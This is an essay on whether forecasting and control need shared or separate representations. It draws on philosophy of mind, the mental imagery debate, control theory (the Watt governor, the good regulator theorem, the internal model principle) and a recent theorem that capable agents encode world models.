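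Burnston, in *Bayes, Predictive Processing, and the Cognitive Architecture of Motor Control*, also objects that even if every part of the brain makes and corrects predictions, the parts need not form one continuous model. Burnston argues that motor control uses models with their own format, whose dimensions include elbow angle and grip force. The concept of grasping has no such dimensions and covers countless movements, so it's hard to see how a thought that contains only the concept could specify one of them.

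Burnston's evidence comes from experiments in which people move a handle to steer a cursor to a target. Franklin and Wolpert shifted the cursor partway through the movement. People corrected for the shift only if it would otherwise have made them miss, and their muscles began to respond within about 90 milliseconds, before they could have noticed the shift and decided what to do. In another study, Braun and colleagues trained one group with sideways shifts and another with vertical ones. When each group then met the other kind of shift, people tended to make errors in the direction they had trained on. They had learned something general, but it was still about directions in space.

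Burnston argues that thoughts can influence movement without specifying it. When a tennis coach shouts "forehand", the word activates a model the player's motor system already has, and it doesn't need to specify any joint angles. Burnston also considers someone who reaches for what they think is a glass of gin and finds it contains petrol. The position of the glass hasn't changed, so some higher-level process has to stop the movement. Burnston argues that this process might still be sensorimotor, since the brain could pair the action with the expected taste.

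The experiments support the claim about format better than the claim about how many models there are. Defenders of predictive processing already allow different levels to use different formats, and a single model with a fast bottom level could also correct a movement in 90 milliseconds. We would need a principled way of counting models to decide whether there is one or several, and nobody seems to have one. Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, doubts that generative models represent anything, because a simple neural network that lets robots get around contains nothing that qualifies as a representation. Facchin concludes that generative models are structures for controlling behaviour. If that is right, perception and action could share a model without sharing a representation.

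### Building the model before knowing the task

A more practical argument for general-purpose models is that people can build them before they know what they will need them for. Suppose someone moving house wants to know which of 12 pieces of furniture will fit in which of 8 alcoves. Trying each piece in each alcove would take 96 attempts. Measuring all the furniture and alcoves takes only 20 sets of measurements, and the owner can do it weeks before deciding what goes where. The same measurements will later help the owner work out whether everything fits in the van.

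Building the model takes effort at the start, which is worthwhile if people use it often enough but may not be for a single question. If the owner only wants to know whether the sofa fits in one alcove, pushing it in is quicker. It is also more reliable, because it doesn't depend on reading a tape measure correctly or copying a number into the right row. Feedback controllers such as the cruise control have a similar advantage.

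Whoever builds the model still has to guess what questions it will need to answer. For example, a list of lengths and widths doesn't help anyone decide which pieces are too heavy for two people to lift. The reuse argument therefore supports models that serve a wide range of purposes, which someone has to choose.

### Does error require content that is independent of use?

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Robert Cummins (1996) gives a philosophical reason for keeping purpose out of content. He starts with a chess machine considering a series of moves. To evaluate them, it must represent the board as it would be afterwards. A fault makes it represent a different board, one where the game is a stalemate, so it rejects the moves.

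The machine has made a mistake, and Cummins thinks we can describe it only if we distinguish the target of a representation from its content. The target is what the machine needs to represent at that point, here the board after the moves. The content is what its representation actually represents, here the stalemate. Error is a mismatch between target and content. If the machine's use of the representation determined its content, there could be no mismatch, because we could always say that the machine was perfectly playing a slightly different game, which Cummins calls "schess".

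Millikan's theory seems to avoid this problem because it appeals to the use that helped ancestors survive, not to whatever use a system happens to make of a representation. In *More about Error* and the chapter that follows it, Cummins replies that a useful representation need not be correct. A trout that treats every small black particle as an insect may do well if enough of them are insects and few are harmful. Correct representations can also be useless. Light bends as it enters water, so an insect above the surface isn't quite where it appears to the trout. If the trout's jumping routine already corrects for this, representing the insect's true position would make the trout correct twice and miss.

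Cummins also thinks use theories get the explanation backwards. An animal's map of its surroundings is useful because it is accurate. If being accurate just meant being useful, accuracy could not explain why the animal finds its way home. In *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, Simms (2004) asks whether representation explains intelligent behaviour or intelligent behaviour explains representation. Simms suspects that the answer differs from one representation to another, and that both kinds can exist in the same mind.

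Millikan answers that proper use leaves plenty of room for error, since a representation may fail to match what its consumer needs it to match. A defender of Millikan can address the circularity problem in a similar way. Past successes determine what the animal's map is supposed to match, and whether it does match explains whether the animal gets home today.

Millikan also has a good objection to Cummins, who holds that a representation represents whatever shares its structure. A chess machine's grid of symbols shares its structure with the stalemate position only under a particular rule for reading it, and for any other position, some rule would match the grid to it. Something has to determine which rule applies, and for Millikan it is how the consumer is designed to read the grid. Because Cummins leaves out the consumer, he has to allow that a representation could be correct even if it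 is upside down for the system using it and makes that system break down.

I think Millikan has the better argument, but this matters less for shared models than it might seem. Both philosophers let purpose determine the target, and Millikan's theory allows several consumers to read the same grid by the same rule. A chess machine could use one format to record the present board, to predict the board three moves ahead and to store a position it is aiming for. The trout example is more of a warning, because an accurate model can serve every purpose only if the processes that use it are set up for an accurate one.

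### When there isn't room for everything

Cummins distinguishes how accurate a representation is from how effective it is. If a map has to fit on one page of an atlas, leaving some things out and distorting others may make it more effective, because a fully accurate map would be unreadable. Capacity, here the size of the page, is the main limit on the one-model view.

A small example shows the limit exactly. Somebody draws a whole number from 0 to 9, each equally likely, and a device can store one bit about it, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Later the device guesses the number, and its error is the squared difference between the guess and the number.

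The best question for this purpose is whether the number is 5 or more. If the answer is no, the device guesses 2, the average of 0 to 4. The squared errors for those five numbers are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so their average is 2. If the answer is yes, the device guesses 7, and the average squared error is also 2.

Now suppose the device must sound an alarm at 9 and at no other number. Its one bit must be the answer to "is it 9?". If the device also uses that bit to guess the number, it is exactly right when the number is 9. Otherwise its best guess is 4, the average of 0 to 8, and the squared errors for those nine numbers add up to 60. The average squared error over all ten numbers is therefore 6, three times as large as before.

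The forecasting bit also works poorly for the alarm. If the alarm sounds whenever the number is 5 or more, it catches every 9 but gives a false alarm in four draws out of ten. If it never sounds, it misses every 9. So with only one bit, the forecaster and the alarm must store different information.

More storage quickly reduces the conflict. With two bits, the device can sort the numbers into four groups. The best groups for forecasting contain three, three, two and two numbers, and their average error is 0.5. If 9 must have its own group, the device does best by sorting the rest into threes, and the error rises only to 0.6. With three bits, the device can form eight groups and put 9 on its own without increasing the forecasting error.

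| Bits stored | Lowest forecasting error | Lowest forecasting error if the alarm must also be perfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The conflict disappears at three bits, which is too few to store the number itself. The two purposes can share a representation if it has enough capacity for the distinctions they require. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks have that capacity and whether training leads them to use it in the same way.

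Time can be limited as well as storage. Cummins imagines a field mouse that has to recognise hawks quickly. Crows are far more common than hawks, but a fast system that mistakes many crows for hawks may keep the mouse safer than a slow one that tells them apart. A bird-watcher with plenty of time would want the slower, more accurate system.

Scarcity can also favour a shared model, if there are enough purposes. Suppose the device has to run ten alarms, one for each number. Ten separate detectors would store ten bits, one for each yes-or-no answer. Storing the number itself takes four bits, and all ten alarms can use it.

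## The view that purpose fixes content but leaves form open

The middle view holds that purpose determines a representation's content, but almost any form will do if the processes that use the representation suit that form. For example, four bits can store a number from 0 to 9 in ordinary binary, but any other scheme that gives each number its own pattern would serve the ten alarms equally well if someone wired the alarms to match. The best-known argument for leaving form open comes from a 1970s dispute among psychologists about mental images.

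### Pictures or descriptions

Many people work out how many windows their house has by picturing it and counting. Hardly anyone in the dispute doubted that people have such experiences. Allan Paivio, Stephen Kosslyn and others thought that something laid out like a picture produces these experiences, while the side led by Zenon Pylyshyn thought that the brain stores abstract descriptions, more like formulas in logic than like pictures or English sentences.

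Experiments on imagined maps seemed to support the view that mental images are like pictures, because people take longer to "scan" between landmarks that are further apart. Pylyshyn's explanation was that people know it takes longer to look across a greater distance on a real map, and they try to behave as if they were looking at one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes a test by Richman, Mitchell and Reznick that supports this explanation. People took longer to scan a distance marked 80 miles than one marked 20 miles, although both were the same length on the map.

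Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no such experiment could settle the matter. A picture in the head has no effect until some process reads it, changes it or compares it with something. Experiments therefore test a representation together with a process, and a theorist who changes the representation can change the process to compensate.

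### How to build a mimic

Anderson's proof divides mental processes into three kinds. An encoding process *E* turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation *T* turns one internal representation into another, and a decoding process *D* turns an internal representation into a response. Suppose one theory uses pictures, and we want a theory that uses descriptions and predicts the same behaviour. Let *f* be a rule that translates each picture into a description, and let *f*⁻¹ be the rule that translates the description back into the picture.

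1. Where the first theory encodes a stimulus as the picture *I*, the new theory encodes it as the description *f*(*I*).
2. Where the first theory changes *I* into *T*(*I*), the new theory translates its description back into a picture, applies the old change, and translates the result into a description. It ends up with *f*(*T*(*I*)), which is the description of the picture in the first theory.
3. Where the first theory produces the response *D*(*I*), the new theory translates its description back into *I* and applies *D*. The response is the same.

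A clerk who receives and returns all figures in Roman numerals could still multiply in Arabic numerals. Given XXIII and XIV, the clerk converts them to 23 and 14, multiplies them to get 322, and writes down CCCXXII. Customers who see only the Roman numerals can't tell which system the clerk used.

The new theory goes through a matching series of states, so it can also reproduce how long people take. But to do so, it must translate, apply the change and translate again in the time the first theory takes for the change alone. Anderson assumes the new system can run fast enough, because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

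The translation has to be reversible, so each picture needs its own description, from which the picture can be computed. "A capital R" is not enough, because it fits an R of any size at any angle. The proof therefore leaves form open but not aspect, since both representations must preserve the same distinctions. For example, a device that records only whether a room is above or below 20 degrees can't mimic one that records the temperature.

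The new theory may seem like a trick, because every step goes back to a picture partway through. Anderson replies that the proof shows only that some mimicking theory exists, and that there is usually a simpler one. His example is an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

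In a picture theory, the letter might be stored as a grid of ones and zeros. A process would turn the grid a few degrees at a time until the letter was upright, then compare it with a stored letter. In a description theory, the letter could be stored as a list of its strokes, their lengths, the angles between them, and the direction of each important point from the centre. Turning the letter changes only the directions, so a process can add a few degrees to each of them at every step without making a grid. Like turning the grid, this takes more steps when the letter is further from upright. Anderson thinks changing the directions slowly is no more arbitrary than turning a picture slowly.

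This argument is about what observers can learn from behaviour, but it also applies to purpose. If a system's job is to give the right response to each stimulus, that job does not require a particular form of representation unless the system runs short of time or memory.

### Hayes-Roth's objections

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth rejected five assumptions:

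- Behaviour cannot distinguish between rival models.
- A reversible translation connects the states of one theory with those of another.
- Description theories are as credible as image theories if they can account for the same data.
- Descriptions make for parsimonious models.
- Image theories are no use for research until somebody states them in operational terms.

Hayes-Roth also argued that differences in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance.

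The objection about translation would do the most damage, because the construction can't begin without a translation. Anderson takes it as generally agreed that descriptions can capture all the information in a picture. Someone who thinks that mental images vary continuously might deny this, because there are more possible curves than finite descriptions, so some curves, unlike circles, have no exact description. But Anderson points out that no system can respond to arbitrarily small differences. A sufficiently detailed description could therefore preserve every difference that matters to behaviour, which seems to be enough for the construction.

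The credibility objection is stronger. A theory gains more credibility from predicting a result than from being adjusted afterwards to fit it. Anderson answers that a representation predicts nothing without assumptions about processes, so a successful prediction supports the two together and not the representation alone. That is true, but a pair that needs a special adjustment after each experiment is still less credible than one that doesn't. Anderson partly accepts this, conceding that the proof doesn't show the rival theories are equally simple and that a theory relying on many such adjustments would become implausible.

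Anderson defended the argument again in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), a response to Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most observers eventually decided that the equivalence was not very interesting. They saw it as an example of a familiar problem in the philosophy of science, that any theory can fit any evidence if its supporters may add whatever assumptions they like. This makes the proof less important as a discovery about mental imagery. But it still shows that either form could serve the purpose, and an engineer choosing between them doesn't have to work out which one a brain uses.

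The argument also covers only behaviour. Anderson allowed that physiological data might one day reveal a representation's form, but thought the existing evidence was too indirect. For example, the right half of the brain seems to be better at spatial tasks, which could mean it stores pictures, or procedures that perform spatial tasks using descriptions. Researchers can inspect trained neural networks much more directly, and two networks with the same outputs can have very different internal states.

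### Limits on time and memory

In Simon's terms, a mimic and its original are informationally equivalent but need not be computationally equivalent, because one may take more work to use.

Simon also defines a looser kind of computational equivalence, in which the amounts of work may differ by a constant factor. If one computer is just like another but takes three times as long over every operation, the two are equivalent in this sense, because speeding up the slower one would remove the difference. But if one form of representation makes rotating shapes three times slower than another does, and drawing logical conclusions three times faster, the two are not equivalent in this sense, because no single change of speed would remove both differences.

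The form that takes the least work depends on the question. In Simon's rectangle puzzle, most people find it easiest to use a drawing to see whether two lines cross. In a harder version, a line from the corner B to F, the midpoint of the opposite long side, crosses the diagonal at H, and J is the midpoint of BF. Simon asked people to work out in their heads whether JH is longer or shorter than HF, and by how much. Most could tell that JH was shorter, but fewer than half could tell that HF was exactly twice as long. Coordinates make that easy to work out. With D at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1), F is at (1, 0), H at (4/3, 1/3) and J at (3/2, 1/2). Horizontally, H is 1/6 of a unit from J and 1/3 of a unit from F.

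Numerals show the same thing. Multiplying 23 by 14 on paper takes four single-digit products, which the usual layout helps us add up. Multiplying XXIII by XIIII (an older way to write 14) symbol by symbol takes 25 products, because each numeral has five symbols. The products come to two Cs, eleven Xs and twelve Is. Exchanging ten Is for an X, and then ten Xs for a C, gives CCCXXII.

Addition is much easier. To add XXIII and XIIII, we can push the symbols together to get XXXIIIIIII and exchange five Is for a V, which gives XXXVII. We don't even need to remember that 3 + 4 = 7. Shopkeepers therefore have little reason to give up Roman numerals unless they often multiply.

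Storing data in a computer involves similar trade-offs. Simon describes a list in which the computer stores each item next to the address of the following one. Inserting an item is easy, because the computer only has to write two addresses, one beside the new item and one beside the item before it. But to find the 500th item, it has to follow 499 links. If it stores the items side by side in an array, it can go straight to the 500th, but inserting an item near the start means moving nearly all the others. Anderson mentions that the programming language LISP originally had only lists, and that a later version, INTERLISP, added arrays and strings because programmers needed them, although lists could hold the same information.

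This leads Anderson to the view that an efficient brain would probably have separate forms for spatial, verbal and abstract information, which fits poorly with the rest of the paper. A theory with only one form would be simpler. But suppose people can match complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones but take longer to match complicated strings of words. A theory with only one form could reproduce this only on the assumption that the brain matches words more slowly than it could. Anderson calls such an assumption "outrageously inefficient".

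The evidence that people match shapes like this is not conclusive. Cooper and Podgorny tested people on polygons with 6 to 24 points and found that complexity had no effect on recognition time. But to test whether people would notice changes, they altered more of the points in the more complicated polygons, so people could have noticed a change while remembering a smaller proportion of the shape. Anderson thinks that even if better experiments confirmed the result, they might show that the brain uses more than one form without showing what those forms are.

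Translating a representation into a more suitable form limits the extra work that the wrong form causes. Copying a list of 1,000 items into an array takes about 1,000 steps. Finding an item at a random position takes about 500 steps in the list and one in the array, so by the third search, copying has saved more steps than it took. But the copy takes up memory. A system with plenty of time can manage with almost any form, and one with plenty of memory can keep several. A system that is short of both needs a form that lets it carry out its most frequent operations in few steps. That restores a link between function and form, as with Mercator's map for sailors.

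But form is linked to particular operations, and prediction and control might use the same ones. Someone who multiplies to forecast a fuel bill and someone who multiplies to set a furnace both have a reason to use Arabic numerals.

### Form as a set of possible changes

In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) define a representation's form in terms of the constraints that fix which computational transformations its vehicle can undergo. They think philosophers have relied too much on analogies with photographs, maps and sentences, which may tell us little about brains or computers. They expect science to find many forms unlike any we use on paper.

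One of their examples is the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's hypothesis about baboons. In some species, females inherit a place in a two-level hierarchy. Families rank above or below one another, and within a family younger adult sisters usually rank above older ones. Females behave according to these ranks. Listeners appear surprised when experimenters play recordings in which a low-ranking female seems to challenge a high-ranking one.

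Camp suggests that baboons represent the hierarchy in something like a family tree. Moving an individual or a family in the tree changes all its relations to the others at once. Suppose there are four families of five females, and the lowest family rises to the top. In a tree, only one branch has to move. A baboon that stored a separate sentence for each pair, such as "X ranks above Y", would need 190 sentences and would have to change 75 of them, because each of the five rising females now ranks above 15 others. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani say that a tree can also help explain what baboons can't do. For example, a tree that represents only rank can't record that two baboons groomed each other yesterday.

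This account affects how we should read Anderson's proof. A baboon could give each female two numbers, one for her family's rank and one for her rank within the family. If changing a family's number reordered everyone in the same way as moving a branch of the tree, and no other changes were possible, the numbers and the tree would have the same form and differ only in vehicle. Anderson has some sympathy with this idea, and agrees that the distinction between two systems becomes almost meaningless when their operations match step by step.

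The grid and the description of the letter R, however, would probably still differ in form. A description can leave out the length of a stroke or change one angle and nothing else, while a grid has to fill in every square. The two go through matching changes when people judge tilted letters, but other changes are possible in only one of them. A single task may therefore not reveal a difference in form that a wider range of tasks would.

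This account ties form to purpose only indirectly. A vehicle's possible transformations depend on the system it belongs to, and purpose helps explain why evolution or an engineer produced that system. The baboon hypothesis gives a case where prediction and control could share a form. A female surprised by a challenge seems to have expected something else, and a female who gives way to a superior is using rank to decide what to do. A tree suits both uses because each requires looking up ranks quickly and updating them when the hierarchy changes.

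Patrick Butlin goes further towards separating form from function in *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022). He argues that models differ from other representations in their content, a conception that recent AI research suggests. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that they differ in form because a model's structure matches the structure of its target, as a scale model's does.

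For example, a learning system might represent that ten minutes of heating warms a room by one degree. It could store this as an equation, in a table or in the weights of a neural network. If content is what makes something a model, all three could be models of the room. This supports the middle view's claim about form, but the example concerns only what counts as a model. A designer choosing between the equation and the table still has to consider how much work each takes to use.

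### Sharing vehicles and contents

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) discusses cases where one vehicle serves two purposes. Potential mates use a firefly's flash to locate a receptive female, but predators can use it to find a small, nutritious insect. Only the mates are cooperating with the sender. A chicken's alarm call is useful to both its audiences. Other chickens learn that a predator is nearby, and the predator learns that the caller has seen it and could easily escape, which may save the predator and the caller a pointless chase.

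It can also happen inside one animal. The worm *C. elegans* makes a balancing movement when it feels pressure at its front end. This reflex would get in the way whenever the worm pushed itself forward, so the motor signal that drives the worm forward also cancels the reflex. On one reading, the signal has directive content for the muscles (move the worm forward) and descriptive content for the balancing mechanism (the worm is about to move), as in a pushmi-pullyu representation, but the vehicle and its form are the same for both. Shea notes that the signal might instead carry two instructions, one to move the muscles and one to switch off the reflex. Other animals may use two separate signals.

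The worm fits the middle view well, but some of Shea's other cases make it harder to say that a difference in purpose always produces a difference in content. Monkeys and people, including infants, can judge roughly how many things they have seen or heard, and find it easier to tell 5 from 10 than 5 from 6. There is evidence that the brain's parietal cortex uses the same activity to record the number of objects, tones or flashes.

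Shea imagines people who have learned to press a button once for each object they see, and to move a slider to show how many tones they hear. He argues that the same activity represents number in both tasks, so the tasks share a content as well as a vehicle, while some other state records what kind of thing the person is counting. The alternative is that the activity represents a number of objects in one task and a number of tones in the other. Shea's reading explains more, because people can also compare the number of tones they hear with the number of objects they see.

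In an experiment by Mante and colleagues, monkeys watched moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether they should respond to the more common colour or to the main direction of movement, and the task could change from one trial to the next. A network in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept both kinds of information in the same pattern of activity, but only the relevant kind had much effect on the monkey's choice. On Shea's account, the activity represents both colour and movement in either task. The monkeys had trained on both tasks, so it was useful for the network to keep both kinds of information. A representation can therefore contain more than its present use requires.

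Shea still thinks that content depends on purpose. On his account, a vehicle represents the information it carries that best explains how the whole system achieves what evolution or learning shaped it to do. But when several tasks share a component, the best explanation may give that component the same content in all of them.

The online essay *On Goal-Models* suggests that an agent's goal could be a "goal-model", which is the same type of thing as its model of the world but represents how the agent wants the world to be. The essay calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because it isn't clear what a world-model is. The proposal is attractive because if a belief and a goal have the same form, an agent can measure the distance between them and act to reduce it. A thermostat, for example, can compare its reading with its set-point directly because both are temperatures on the same scale.

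The alternative the author has in mind is a utility function that scores every possible outcome, as in decision theory. This works well for simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. It works less well for an architect, who may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together but no idea how to score every worse cathedral. Similarly, a rocket homing in on a target doesn't need to calculate how bad it would be to miss on either side, because it only has to keep correcting its course.

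According to the essay, this works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A teenager who wants to run a large company, for example, can't simply steer towards that goal and first has to choose between very different plans.

One reader of *On Goal-Models* compares goal-models to decision transformers, AI systems that learn to predict what happens in records such as those of people playing video games. Given the goal of winning, such a system predicts what a player who goes on to win would do next, and then does it. According to the reader, this works fairly well without a utility function, but the system has no notion of cause and effect. If it learned from records of a house that left out the weather, it would find that open windows often go with warm rooms, because people open windows on hot days. Given the goal of a warm room, it might then open a window in January and make the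 room colder.

A goal-model also leaves out information that some controllers need. A household that wants its living room at 20 degrees but worries about fuel bills has to decide whether 19 degrees would be good enough. A representation of a room at 20 degrees, however detailed, doesn't contain the answer. The household also has to represent how much it minds the missing degree compared with the cost of heating.

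## Does controlling a system require a model of it?

A forecaster needs a model of its system, meaning information about how the system changes from one state to the next. If a controller needs no such model, its representations may have little in common with a forecaster's. If it needs a complete one, a single model could be used for both forecasting and control. The usual test case is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century.

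### The Watt governor

A steam engine slows down when the load from the machines it drives increases and speeds up when the load decreases. Watt's governor keeps the speed nearly steady by adjusting the steam supply. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, partly closing the steam valve through a linkage and slowing the engine. If it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens, letting in more steam.

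At a steady speed, the arms settle at an angle *θ* from the vertical, where

cos *θ* = *g*/(*lω*²)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *ω* is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Half-metre arms settle at about 60 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 66 degrees when it turns 66 times a minute. The formula does not include the engine's load or the steam pressure, and no part of the governor measures either.

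The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor regulates the engine without representing anything, and that minds might work in a similar way. He gave four reasons for denying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. First, standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Second, a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Third, the two don't properly correlate unless the engine is running steadily, because otherwise the arms lag behind it. Fourth, the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and van Gelder thought this relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

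Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that explanations of the governor rely on the arm angle standing for the speed, whether or not they use the word "representation". A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put information about the speed into a form that the linkage could use. Because the linkage uses the angle to control the valve, the angle does more than correlate with the speed. The lag between the speed and the angle shows only that the angle can be slightly wrong, as any representation can. A state can also represent something that it affects.

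Bechtel seems right that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. This is compatible with Ward's doubt about the governor, since Ward's test is for directive representations and the arm angle could be purely descriptive. But a reading of one quantity is much less than a model of the engine, because the arms carry no information about how the engine will respond to more steam, which a forecaster would need.

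In *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, Bechtel (2011) makes the stronger claim that every control system must use representations. A furnace on a timer seems to be a counterexample, because it runs without any information about the room. Bechtel could reply that the timer represents the time of day, as he says the body's daily clocks do, but the timer would still not represent the thing it controls.

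The governor can work with so little information because feedback reaches it almost at once. Bechtel's lecture *Representations in the Brain* describes an example from Rick Grush in which a controller on Earth runs the heating on a remote space station. Suppose signals take ten minutes each way, and the station cools by a degree every ten minutes when the heater is off and warms at the same rate when it is on. When the controller receives a reading of 20 degrees from a cooling station, the station is already at 19, and it will be at 18 before a command to heat arrives. When the station is warming, the same delay lets it reach 22 before a command to stop heating arrives.

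Engineers can prevent these swings with an emulator, an Earth-based model of the heating plant that predicts the station's temperature from the commands the controller has sent. The controller can then send a command early enough to arrive when the station reaches 20 degrees. This controller needs a forecast, so it and a forecaster could share a model of how fast the station warms and cools.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

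In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Their theorem concerns a single decision. The world is in one of several possible states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state exactly and chooses an action, perhaps at random, and the state and action together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. Low entropy makes outcomes predictable but not necessarily desirable, so a heater that always left the room at 5 degrees would count as good.

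In any given state, all the actions a good regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome was already more common overall. Since varying its actions has no benefit, the simplest good regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby call this rule from states to actions a model.

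For example, a heater might keep a room at 20 degrees by being off in mild weather, on low in cold weather and on high in freezing weather. Its settings mirror the weather, but the rule contains no information about how the weather changes or what would happen if the heater were on high on a mild day. In a cellar that stays equally cold all year, the best rule might be to leave the heater on low whatever the weather, so its setting wouldn't mirror anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object for this reason that a fixed rule is no real evidence of a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only good regulators that are no more complicated than necessary.

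John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, repaired the theorem in 2021 in two steps. First, the regulator receives only evidence about the state, so its best action depends on the probability of each state given that evidence. Second, it must store information about the evidence before it receives one of several possible tasks.

In the earlier example, the threshold for acting on a chance of frost was 12.5% for the tomatoes and 50% for the road. Suppose a caretaker hears the chance in the evening, makes a note, and learns only later which of the two to protect. If no other job can come up, the note only has to record whether the chance is below both thresholds, between them or above both. But if jobs with any threshold can come up, the note has to record the chance itself, because for any two different chances, some job would require acting at one and not the other.

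In general, Wentworth's regulator must store the probabilities of all the states if the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one task. This argument shows that some regulators need a model to do their best, whereas the earlier one about measuring furniture showed only that a reusable model can save work. But Wentworth's argument assumes that the regulator chooses perfectly and decides only once, so it doesn't show what a regulator must know about how its actions change the world over time.

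### Modelling the disturbance

Some controllers need a model of what disturbs a system, even if they need no model of the system itself. The main result is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976.

The cruise control in the earlier example set the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed. It could never remove the shortfall completely, because with no shortfall it would have closed the throttle. Integral action solves this problem by adding up the errors over time. If *u* is the throttle angle, *r* is the speed the driver wants and *y* is the actual speed, the controller might apply this rule once a second:

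next *u* = *u* + 0.05(*r* − *y*)

On level ground, the car goes 65 miles per hour with the throttle at 6.5 degrees, since each degree adds 10 miles per hour. A 1 percent hill slows it to 60, so the controller adds 0.25 degrees, which recovers 2.5 miles per hour. A second later it adds another 0.125 degrees. The error halves every second, and the throttle approaches 7 degrees, which keeps the car at exactly 65 on the hill. If the engine weakens by 10 percent, the error shrinks by 45 percent a second instead of 50, but it still approaches zero.

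Once the error is zero, the controller gets no more information about the hill, but it must keep supplying the extra half degree. A built-in half degree would work only for this hill, so the controller needs a part that can hold *any* constant value with no input. The running total does this because adding zero leaves it unchanged. A constant slope follows the same rule, since its next value equals its present one. In this sense, the controller contains a generator of constants, which is a model of the disturbance.

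Other disturbances need other generators. If the hill gets steeper by 0.1% every second, the running total alone leaves the car 1 mile per hour too slow while the steepening lasts. A second running total that adds up the first can remove this error, because it can produce a steadily growing throttle angle. For a road that rises and falls in regular waves, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

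Francis and Wonham's result applies to linear systems in which the controller must remove the error completely and still do so after small changes in the system. Without that last requirement, a controller could measure the slope and add half a degree of throttle for each 1% of slope, which works only while the engine has exactly the strength the designer assumed.

So the controller has to model a *class* of disturbances, such as all constant slopes, but not the whole car. On level ground, an engine that has lost 10 percent of its strength needs about 7.2 degrees of throttle to hold 65. A healthy engine needs the same throttle on a 1.4 percent hill, so the running total is the same in both cases. The controller can hold the speed without telling them apart, but a forecaster has to tell them apart to predict the car's speed on the next hill.

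### Extracting a model from a capable agent

The governor and the cruise control each do one kind of job. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that even highly intelligent behaviour could work like this, with no explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how well an agent can pursue many different goals without a world model. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a particular action in a particular state will lead to each possible next state.

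Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change.
- Given the same goal and the same history, the agent always does the same thing.
- For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

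The proof gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose a robot has to press the ignition button on an old boiler ten times, resetting the boiler after each attempt, and each press has a 70 percent chance of lighting it. Before it starts, the robot must commit to getting either at most *r* ignitions or more than *r*. If *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65 percent chance of success. If *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 percent chance.

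An observer who sees a perfect robot switch at this point can conclude, without watching the boiler, that it lights between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 presses, the range narrows to about one percentage point. Repeating this for every state and action recovers all the transition probabilities.

A less than perfect agent switches less precisely. If the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

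√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate has a *δ* of 0.5. For this agent, when *P* is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if *n* is 101, and at most 0.01 if *n* is 10,001. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. But the bound is loose for rare events. When *P* is 0.001 and *n* is 101, it allows an error of about 0.006, which is six times *P*.

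The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent must achieve all its goals with its next action, even perfect choices do not narrow the possible range of any single transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. A robot that prefers the left of two buttons might do so because the left one works 90 percent of the time and the right one 60 percent, or because the left one works 2 percent of the time and the right one 1 percent.

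Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's fourth assumption. But the average error was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on agents being competent at every goal, though the environment was tiny.

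The theorem shows that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, *encodes* a model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem requires the agent to have certain information but leaves open what form it takes, so an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy it, even though no entry would look like a forecast. A planner could compute the table from an explicit model, and an observer could recover the model from the table, but forecasting the boiler's behavior from the table would take far more work than from the model.

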